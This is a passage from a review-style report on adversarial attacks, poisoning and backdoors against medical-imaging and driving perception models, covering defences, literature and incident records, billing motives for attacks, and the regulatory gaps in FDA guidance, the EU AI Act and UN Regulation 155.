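| Adversarial training, stop signs | Patches on stop signs | Clean precision down from 0.562 to 0.539 | No |
| Randomly generated detectors (AdROD) | Patches on several kinds of object | About 13 times the running time if always on | Yes, but the attack may have been too weak |
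| Ultrasound filtering | Speckle noise, in part | Almost no loss on clean images | No |
| Rejecting altered scans | Noise large enough to detect | Some clean scans rejected | Not in the cancer-imaging comparison; a similar detector failed |
| Randomized smoothing | Any change shorter than the radius | Lower clean accuracy; many runs per image | Proof covers all attacks within the radius |
| Patch masking (ObjectSeeker) | Patches within stated limits, for certified objects | About 97 times the running time | Proof covers all attacks within the limits |
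| Spectral signatures and clustering | Visible-patch backdoors | Needs the training data | No |
| Cross-sensor checks | False data that contradict another sensor | False alarms and needless braking | Yes; the frustum attack defeated simple checks |
| Image signing | Changes made after signing | Secure keys and compatible equipment | Protection rests on cryptography and secret keys |

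## Literature reviews, incident records and practitioner surveys

Experiments can show that an attack works, but evidence of how often anyone tries one outside a laboratory has to come from incident records and from people who run these systems. Literature reviews show which risks each field has studied and which it has ignored.

### What developers mean by robustness

*A Survey on Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Litjens, Kooi and colleagues, 2017) summarised more than 300 papers, most of them less than a year old. Litjens and colleagues note that hospitals have millions of images but few reliable labels, and that experts often disagree about what an image shows. In one collection of lung CT scans marked by four radiologists, the disputed nodules outnumbered the unanimous ones by three to one. Models can also fail badly on rare conditions. The survey's discussion of these challenges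 does not cover deliberately altered images.

Some of what they found convenient for developers also helps attackers. They value the PACS as a source of training images, but security researchers worry that attackers could get in through it. They also note that three landmark studies used Inception v3, perhaps only because popular software offered it by default. Bortsova and colleagues later found that attacks transfer best between models with the same architecture, so a shared default makes attacks easier for someone without access to the target model.

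*Medical Image Analysis using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Anwar, Majid and colleagues, 2017) compares models by accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and Dice score. The accuracies it lists run from 75% for diabetic eye disease to 99.8% for sorting images by type. (Its formula for recall is wrong because it divides the true positives by all correct answers instead of all actual cases.) None of these measures shows whether a model is vulnerable to attack. The retinal classifier that fell from 91% accuracy to 0% under faint noise would have been listed at 91%. The paper treats noise as a flaw of the imaging process that software can filter out beforehand, but the thyroid ultrasound tests showed that deliberate noise is harder to remove.

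For autonomous driving, Feng and colleagues make robustness a basic requirement alongside accuracy and speed, and define it as coping with bad weather, unfamiliar scenes and faulty sensors. They complain that average precision doesn't measure robustness and that KITTI contains only sunny daytime scenes from one German city. They don't list attacks among their open problems, but two of the faults they do list resemble later attacks. They warn that data from unsynchronised sensors can cause severe errors, which the DejaVu attack does deliberately. They also report that a detector tolerates random labelling mistakes much better than a consistent bias, which is the kind of error a poisoner introduces.

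Timing partly explains why the medical reviews don't cover attacks. According to Dong and colleagues, the first systematic tests of attacks on medical imaging models date from 2018. Timing is a weaker explanation for the driving review, which appeared in 2019, after the sticker attacks on stop signs. Feng and colleagues were probably asking a different question. None of the three reviews tells readers that a system that handles fog and a broken camera well may still be easy to fool.

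### What the security reviews count

Dong and colleagues list nearly 60 papers on attacking medical imaging models. About four in five include a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's internals, while only six include an attack that queries the model without that knowledge. Dong and colleagues consider attacks without inside knowledge closer to practice, so most of this research studies the less realistic case.

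Their list covers only attacks on models that have already been trained, so it can't be used to judge how much work exists on backdoors. It includes the forged mammograms of Zhou and colleagues as well as attacks with faint noise. For each paper, it gives the task, the attacker's knowledge, the method and the type of image, but not whether the attack was ever tested against a radiologist, a hospital network or a commercial product.

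Khan, Islam and Hasan began *SoK* with 124 papers on attacking vehicles and kept 48, all peer-reviewed and published between 2019 and 2025. They filtered by topic and date, so the 76 excluded papers aren't necessarily worse. They identified 20 attack methods in the remaining 48. The table gives their main counts, which overlap because one paper can belong to several groups.

| Feature of the paper | Papers out of 48 |
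|---|---|
| Alters what a sensor records | 41 |
| Targets the processing, including training | 7 |
| Interferes at the fusion stage | 6 |
| Attacks a system that fuses sensors | 7 |
| Includes real-world testing | 15 |
| Offers a defence designed for several sensors | 16 |

The shortage of fusion studies is the most useful finding, because production vehicles increasingly rely on fusion. Khan and colleagues found only four papers that attacked several sensors at once. They blame the cost of the equipment, the mix of expertise required and a habit of assuming that fusion is safe. Researchers who successfully attack one sensor often recommend adding another without testing whether that would help. Khan and colleagues also found no study of slow sabotage, such as gradually spoiling a LiDAR's calibration, which might be harder to notice than a sudden failure.

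Some of the counts are unreliable. Khan and colleagues write that only 15 papers include real-world testing, but their table lists real-world conditions, such as weather or time of day, for more than 15. They also say that about 75% of the studies offer no defence or only a narrow one, which is inconsistent with 16 of 48 offering a broader one. The general finding of many single-sensor attacks and few fusion attacks doesn't depend on these figures.

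### Why successful attacks are over-represented

Researchers who fail to break a model may have nothing to submit, so the literature can overstate how often attacks succeed. Suppose that 100 teams each try an attack on a commercial product and ten succeed. If eight of the successful teams and nine of the 90 unsuccessful ones publish, the success rate across the 17 papers will be 47%, compared with a true rate of 10%.

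Wang and colleagues reported two sticker attacks that worked on production cars and 28 that failed. If they had reported only the two successes, readers would have thought both attacks were reliable on a modern car. Counts of attack methods have the same problem, because a method can get onto a list of 20 by working in one setting, however often it fails in others.

The volume of research doesn't measure the danger either. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, wrote that several papers on adversarial examples were appearing each day, which shows how much the topic interests researchers. Criminals don't publish, and a company that suffers an attack may prefer to keep quiet, so the literature could exaggerate how well attacks work and still miss real ones.

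### Demonstrations, accidents and malice

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, March 2019) that no one had yet found a cutting-edge attack in health care. Finlayson was also first author of the early tests on eyes, chests and skin. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre where two of the paper's authors worked, likewise announced that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild". Both statements are more than seven years old. The best-documented cases since then are still researchers' demonstrations, though this is less reassuring than it seems.

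Many alarming stories about driving systems involve either no attacker or a researcher acting as one. Tencent's security laboratory used stickers to steer a Tesla into the wrong lane during a test. The 2018 Uber crash that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, involved an ordinary failure. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

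Outsiders have also deliberately interfered with driverless vehicles. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The activists did not need gradients or computed patterns, and stopping may well have been the right response to an object on the bonnet. The incidents still show that people will interfere with these vehicles when it is easy and they have a reason.

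Four kinds of public record might contain a malicious attack.

| Record | What gets into it | What it would need to reveal an attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Mostly events that the press has covered | Someone must already have discovered the attack |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques, with case studies of real incidents and research exercises | A victim or investigator willing to describe it |
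| US vehicle crash reports | Crashes, with details such as place, speed and weather | The sensor data, which the public reports leave out |
| FDA device reports | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions linked to medical devices | Someone must notice the wrong reading and suspect the software |

The crash reports are the most systematic of the four. Khan and colleagues count 617 crashes of automated vehicles between July 2021 and May 2024, and cite them as a sign of growing use, not of attacks. A report that a car hit a stationary object in daylight is equally consistent with a dirty lens, a software fault or an adversarial patch. If a false obstacle made a car brake without a collision, there would usually be no report.

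A full investigation can reveal more than a routine incident record. In the Tempe case, federal investigators reconstructed, moment by moment, how the software had classified the woman the car hit. With stored camera images, they might also have spotted an unusual poster or sticker, had there been one. Few crashes get such a thorough investigation, and a laser or pulsed light leaves no physical evidence at the scene.

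Attacks on medical imaging would be harder still to recognise. If faint noise added to a scan made a model miss a tumour, the error would look like any other missed tumour, and doctors might not discover it for months. Even then, they would need an untouched copy of the scan to prove tampering.

If each attack had only a 1% chance of being recognised and recorded, there would be a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of 100 attacks appeared in the record. If the chance were 50%, at least one of just ten attacks would almost certainly be recorded. No one has measured the actual chance, so an empty record rules out frequent, conspicuous attacks but not occasional, subtle ones.

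### What practitioners report

Asking practitioners avoids some of these gaps, because they may know of incidents that never became public. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft published interviews with 28 organisations that use machine learning. Twenty-five said they lacked the right tools to secure their models, and poisoning was the attack they worried about most. These answers are evidence of poor preparation but don't show that attacks had occurred. Grosse and colleagues later surveyed 139 industry practitioners and found some who had encountered real attacks on their systems.

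Both studies covered many industries, so neither gives a rate for radiology or driving. The samples are also too small to detect rare attacks reliably. If one organisation in 500 had suffered an attack, a random sample of 139 would have about a 24% chance of including at least one victim. Respondents can report only attacks they noticed and are willing to admit.

An older survey of doctors gives better evidence about motive. In 1998, researchers at the American Medical Association asked a national sample of US physicians whether they manipulated insurers' rules to get care covered. Of the 720 who replied, 39% said that in the previous year they had at least sometimes exaggerated a patient's condition, changed the billing diagnosis or reported symptoms that the patient didn't have. No AI was involved, but these doctors were already altering the information insurers received to change coverage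 decisions.

### Billing as a motive

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argue that medical attacks are a concern because healthcare providers already adjust their billing to get paid more. US insurers process billions of claims a year, increasingly with machine learning. Hospitals and doctors want to maximise the payments that insurers want to minimise. Some providers already "upcode", billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed. Other adjustments are less clearly wrong. For example, the Endocrine Society advised doctors treating obese patients to bill for components of metabolic syndrome, such as high blood pressure, rather than for the syndrome itself, because insurers would probably refuse to pay for it.

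Finlayson and colleagues then imagine how this could extend to images. An insurer agrees to pay for removing a mole only if a classifier labels its photograph malignant. Dishonest clinics respond by sending photographs of other patients' moles. The insurer starts checking that each photograph belongs to the right patient, so the clinics send the right photograph with invisible noise added. A clinic could also avoid editing the file by photographing the mole at an angle that causes the classifier to mislabel it. Finlayson and colleagues also suggest that a company could add noise to patients' post-treatment images to make a drug trial look successful.

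This is a plausible motive, and it removes one of the attacker's main obstacles, because a dermatologist doesn't have to break into a network to alter an image she took herself. MITRE ATLAS describes a precedent outside medicine, in which two people in China fooled a tax office's face-recognition system with manipulated video and used the access to issue fraudulent invoices, collecting about $77 million.

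But the argument shows only that someone could profit. Adding noise to an image is worthwhile only where a model's reading of it decides the payment, and ordinary upcoding requires no machine learning. In the mole example, a laboratory would normally examine the removed tissue, and a clinic whose "melanomas" kept turning out to be harmless would attract attention. Dong and colleagues call financial gain the biggest incentive for attacks, and *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 review of ophthalmology, lists reasons why US health care is prone to them. These later reviews add little independent support because both draw on Finlayson's work.

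### Attack or workaround?

Slee objects that the *Science* article treats doctors as suspects. He defines a workaround as an input designed to make a model correct a mistake, and an attack as an input designed to make it commit a mistake. A researcher in a laboratory can tell the two apart because the right answer is known, but in a clinic there may be no agreed answer. If a doctor rewords a record so that an algorithm approves a painkiller, whether this is an attack or a workaround depends on whether the patient needed the drug, which is the question in dispute.

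Slee's main example comes from welfare offices in Ontario, where caseworkers learned to enter clients' details in ways that led the software to a fair decision. He argues that rigid systems depend on people who do this. Treating the provider as the likely attacker therefore means taking the insurer's side, especially since some insurers may refuse valid claims, hoping that few patients will appeal.

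This criticism is partly unfair, because Finlayson and colleagues raise the painkiller case themselves and accept that a wish to provide good care could motivate many manipulations. But they still call these manipulations adversarial attacks, and that label matters if an insurer uses it to decide whom to investigate.

The practical dispute is over their proposal to store a "fingerprint" of each image when the camera or scanner captures it, which would reveal later changes much as a digital signature does. Slee fears that this would stop workarounds as well as attacks and reduce doctors to data-entry clerks. But a fingerprint would not stop a doctor, honest or dishonest, from choosing a billing code, rewording a note or holding the camera at a different angle, which are the workarounds honest doctors are most likely to use.

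Slee's objection is strongest for codes and wording, where doctors have real discretion, and weakest for computed noise, which contains no information about the patient. A doctor who thinks the model has misclassified a mole can say so openly. If insurers gave doctors a quick way to do that and recorded the reasons, honest doctors would have less need for workarounds, and secretly altering an image would be harder to excuse.

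## The evidence regulators ask for

No major US, EU or UN rule expressly requires manufacturers to show through testing that their perception models resist poisoning and evasion. Several official documents name these attacks, but most are recommendations or voluntary standards. A manufacturer can meet a recommendation in another way or ignore a voluntary standard, although a regulator or customer may ask why.

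### Medical devices in the United States

The binding US rule is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software and can connect to the internet. In *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, treats even a device with a USB port as able to connect. The manufacturer has four duties, none specific to machine learning: submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities found after sale, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, provide updates, and list the software components.

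The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026) recommends assuming that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter data in transit. This assumption is realistic, since Mirsky and colleagues intercepted readable CT scans on a hospital's network. The recommended tests include vulnerability scanning, code analysis and attempts to break into the product. The list is open-ended but does not include adversarial examples or poisoned training data. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance mandates no specific technical measures.

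The FDA expects less documentation for changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and its examples include changing an algorithm without changing the software's structure or connections. Retraining a model on new scans seems to fit that description, so the policy could reduce scrutiny of backdoors even though retraining gives an attacker a new chance to plant one.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, lists data poisoning, model evasion and backdoors among the threats and sets two minimum tests, fuzz testing and penetration testing. Fuzz testing feeds the software malformed input, such as a damaged image file, to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. But an adversarial X-ray is a valid file, which the software processes normally before returning the wrong diagnosis. Penetration testers try to break into the product. They could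 also attack the model, but the FDA doesn't tell them to in the draft. A device could therefore pass both tests without anyone computing an adversarial example.

Reviewers can still ask for more under the draft, because the manufacturer must explain why its tests suit the risks of its model. Against evasion, the FDA suggests considering adversarial training and reporting any loss of accuracy. Against poisoning, it suggests authenticating and cleaning the data, looking for anomalies, storing cryptographic hashes (short codes that change if a file changes) and adversarial training. Adversarial training is an odd choice here, since its usual form protects against altered inputs and not against mislabelled training images. Hashes would also fail to reveal mislabelling that happened before they were computed, for example if a labelling firm had labelled every image of a mole with pen marks as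 malignant.

The draft's request for the origin of any pretrained model and its training data may be more useful against backdoors. A manufacturer that built its product on a downloaded model might not be able to answer.

The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had put it on the lower of its two priority lists for fiscal 2026. It is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

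FDA reviewers are already asking about these risks. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a "dramatic increase" in cybersecurity questions about AI devices, including on data poisoning and control of training data. Some of the questions concerned products that don't connect to the internet. The law firm gives no figures, and it sees only its own clients' applications. Most devices reach the US market after the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing one, and the FDA can reject that claim if the security evidence is inadequate. But a manufacturer might satisfy a question about poisoning by describing who had access to the data, without testing anything.

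The most detailed list of threats is in CR515, *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning* (2025), a voluntary document from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes standards for medical technology. According to Hogan Lovells, it lists 15 types of threat, including poisoning, evasion and compromised machine-learning libraries, and gives guidance on assessing and reducing them. The FDA dates its recognition of the report to December 2025, but recognition does not make it compulsory. The Federal Register's *Modifications to the List of Recognized Standards, Recognition List Number* (2026) describes the list as help for manufacturers who "elect" to declare that they conform. Arnett points out in *FDA Recognizes AAMI CR515 AI/ML-Enabled Device Cybersecurity* that hospitals can now ask suppliers about CR515 before buying, which may put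 some pressure on them.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to a binding duty to resist these attacks. It requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient to attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, and adversarial examples. The Act also requires developers to test their systems against metrics and thresholds they set in advance, but Article 15 doesn't specify which attacks to test, a perturbation budget or a passing score.

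The EU AI Act treats diagnostic software as high-risk if EU medical device law requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, to assess it, as it does for most such software. The notified body will check the AI Act's requirements in the same assessment. If it is not satisfied with the manufacturer's tests, it must run its own, and as a last resort it can demand access to the trained model and its parameters. That access would let it carry out white-box attacks, which independent researchers usually can't.

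None of this applies to medical devices yet. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They moved the date for AI in medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* shows. The European Parliament said the delay was meant to ensure that the necessary standards are ready. A manufacturer that follows an officially adopted standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers, so most manufacturers will probably run an adaptive attack if the standard requires one, but few will if it requires only a written risk assessment.

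Until the EU AI Act's requirements for medical devices take effect in 2028, manufacturers must follow the Medical Device Regulation, which requires them to take information security into account but doesn't name poisoning or adversarial examples. Devices already on sale by then may stay exempt for longer, since the Act doesn't apply to them until their design changes significantly.

Cars are on a separate list in the AI Act, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly. Europe already requires type approval, in which a public authority approves each model of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, and legislators did not want a second set of procedures to interfere with this. The European Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future type-approval rules for AI safety components. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices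 to the same list, so Article 15 would no longer apply directly to them either.

### Vehicles

UN Regulation 155 is the main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity. It has applied to all new cars sold in the EU since July 2024, and Japan and other countries have also adopted it. Manufacturers need a certificate for their cybersecurity management system, which is their set of procedures for finding and handling risks throughout a vehicle's life. They must also assess the risks to each vehicle type and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of its protections before approval. The approval authority then checks a sample of these protections on a vehicle.

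An annex to the regulation lists threats that manufacturers must consider. These include false satellite-navigation signals, false messages from other vehicles and sensor tampering, for which the annex gives the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The annex does not mention adversarial examples or poisoned training data. Manufacturers must also consider other relevant risks, so an authority could ask about a laser aimed at the LiDAR. It is less clear whether the regulation covers a sticker on a stop sign, because it defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and the person placing the sticker does not touch any of these.

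ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It deals mainly with errors that arise without an attacker, such as those caused by gaps in the training data. Developers who follow it set requirements for their datasets, check the data against them and document an argument that the AI is safe enough. Good records of where data came from could help expose poisoning, but a dataset can meet every requirement for coverage and quality and still contain a few hundred images with a trigger.

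In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards instead of seeking type approval. Those standards do not cover attacks on perception models. However, in its 2022 cybersecurity best practices, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) advises manufacturers to consider altered road signs, blinded cameras, jammed or falsified LiDAR and radar signals, and false positives in machine learning. This guidance describes sensor deception better than UN Regulation 155 does, but it is only a recommendation.

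In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a binding rule banning automated driving software from companies with certain ties to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. The rule may keep out some potential attackers, but it requires no test of the model and does not protect against a poisoned public dataset.

| Sector | Rule | Legal force | Threat named | Test required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
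| Medical | US section 524B | Binding | Security vulnerabilities in general | None specific to AI models |
| Medical | FDA cybersecurity guidance, 2026 | Recommendation | Attackers on the hospital network, among others | None; fuzz and penetration tests recommended |
| Medical | FDA draft guidance on AI, 2025 | Draft recommendation | Poisoning, evasion, backdoors | None; fuzz and penetration tests are the recommended minimum |
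| Medical | AAMI CR515 | Voluntary | 15 types, including poisoning and evasion | None |
| Medical | EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for devices from August 2028 | Poisoning, tampered components, adversarial examples | Testing required, but no particular attack |
| Driving | UN Regulation 155 | Binding where adopted | False signals, sensor tampering | "Appropriate and sufficient" tests of protections |
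| Driving | ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Mainly errors without an attacker | None by law; safety evidence expected |
| Driving | NHTSA best practices, 2022 | Recommendation | Altered signs, blinded cameras, false LiDAR and radar signals | None; penetration tests recommended |

Medical regulators are more explicit about attacks on models, but the vehicle rule is the only one in the table that already requires manufacturers to test their protections before an authority approves the product.

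### The case for mandatory testing

Ordinary validation can't replace testing a model with deliberate attacks. The FDA's draft guidance on AI suggests that data from at least three US sites may be appropriate for validating a device. Such data helps show whether a model works on different patients and scanners, but data from more hospitals would not have revealed how easily faint noise could fool the retinal classifier that Finlayson and colleagues attacked.

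Only the manufacturer can easily test a product's robustness. A hospital or car buyer has no practical way to compare products. Sign-recognition tests on production cars showed that results from research models are a poor guide to how commercial ones perform. If nobody requires manufacturers to test, a company that spends money on robustness can't easily prove it to customers, who may think a competitor's product is just as safe even if the competitor spent nothing.

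The FDA accepts that no one can calculate the likelihood of a cyberattack from past incidents, and it tells manufacturers to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness. Adversarial tests measure this, so the lack of recorded attacks is not a strong objection to them.

### The case against

Regulators would first have to decide what attack a product must survive, and researchers have not agreed on one. An attacker might change every pixel by 1/255 or by 8/255, cover a small area with a patch, or replace a tumour with healthy tissue. A model can resist one of these and fail completely against another. A limit on pixel changes is also of little use for a car, where the attacker is more likely to use a poster or a laser.

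A pass mark could make products worse. In the tests by Mouton and colleagues, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack on colorectal tissue from almost zero to 57.5%, but lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1%. If a share q of all images were attacked, the two models would be right equally often when

88.6(1 − q) = 76.1(1 − q) + 57.5q

which gives a q of about 18%. Unless attackers altered more than one image in six, the model that passed the test would make more mistakes overall. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, and a targeted attack on one patient may be worse than a random mistake. But no hospital faces attacks on anything like that scale.

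Manufacturers could also game a fixed test. The "ensemble everything everywhere" defence hid its model's gradients, and it did well under a standard package of attacks but failed once researchers adapted their attack to it. A company might hide gradients without meaning to cheat, or it might cheat deliberately, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. An adaptive attack is harder to game, but its result depends on the attacker's skill, so two laboratories could give the same product very different scores.

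Cost is a weaker objection to testing with digital attacks than with physical ones. Running 100 steps of PGD on 10,000 images takes a million gradient calculations, about as many as ten passes through a training set of 100,000 images. The larger expense is paying a specialist to adapt the attack. Physical attacks tested in road trials require vehicles, equipment and a closed track, and the manufacturer might have to repeat the trials after every software update. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Its comments concern generative AI devices, not adversarial testing, but a small manufacturer could make the same complaint about an expensive test.

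The Chamber supports the FDA's idea of sorting generative AI devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Regulators could set adversarial testing requirements the same way. A model that reorders a patient queue before any doctor sees the scans would need a more demanding test than one that outlines an organ for a radiologist to check.

Most of these objections apply more to a pass mark than to a duty to test and report. A regulator could require the manufacturer to state which attackers it considered, have independent specialists attack the model with full knowledge of its defences, and disclose the model's accuracy before and after the attack. It could then weigh a poor result against the product's benefits, much as drug regulators weigh side effects. Publishing every detail might help attackers, so the regulator could keep the attack confidential and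 release only summary figures.

Regulators would still need different evidence about poisoning, because no one can test a finished model for every possible trigger, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable in practice. Regulators could require signed records of who supplied and labelled the training data. They could also require a drill in which outsiders plant a known trigger in a copy of the data and the manufacturer's staff try to find it.
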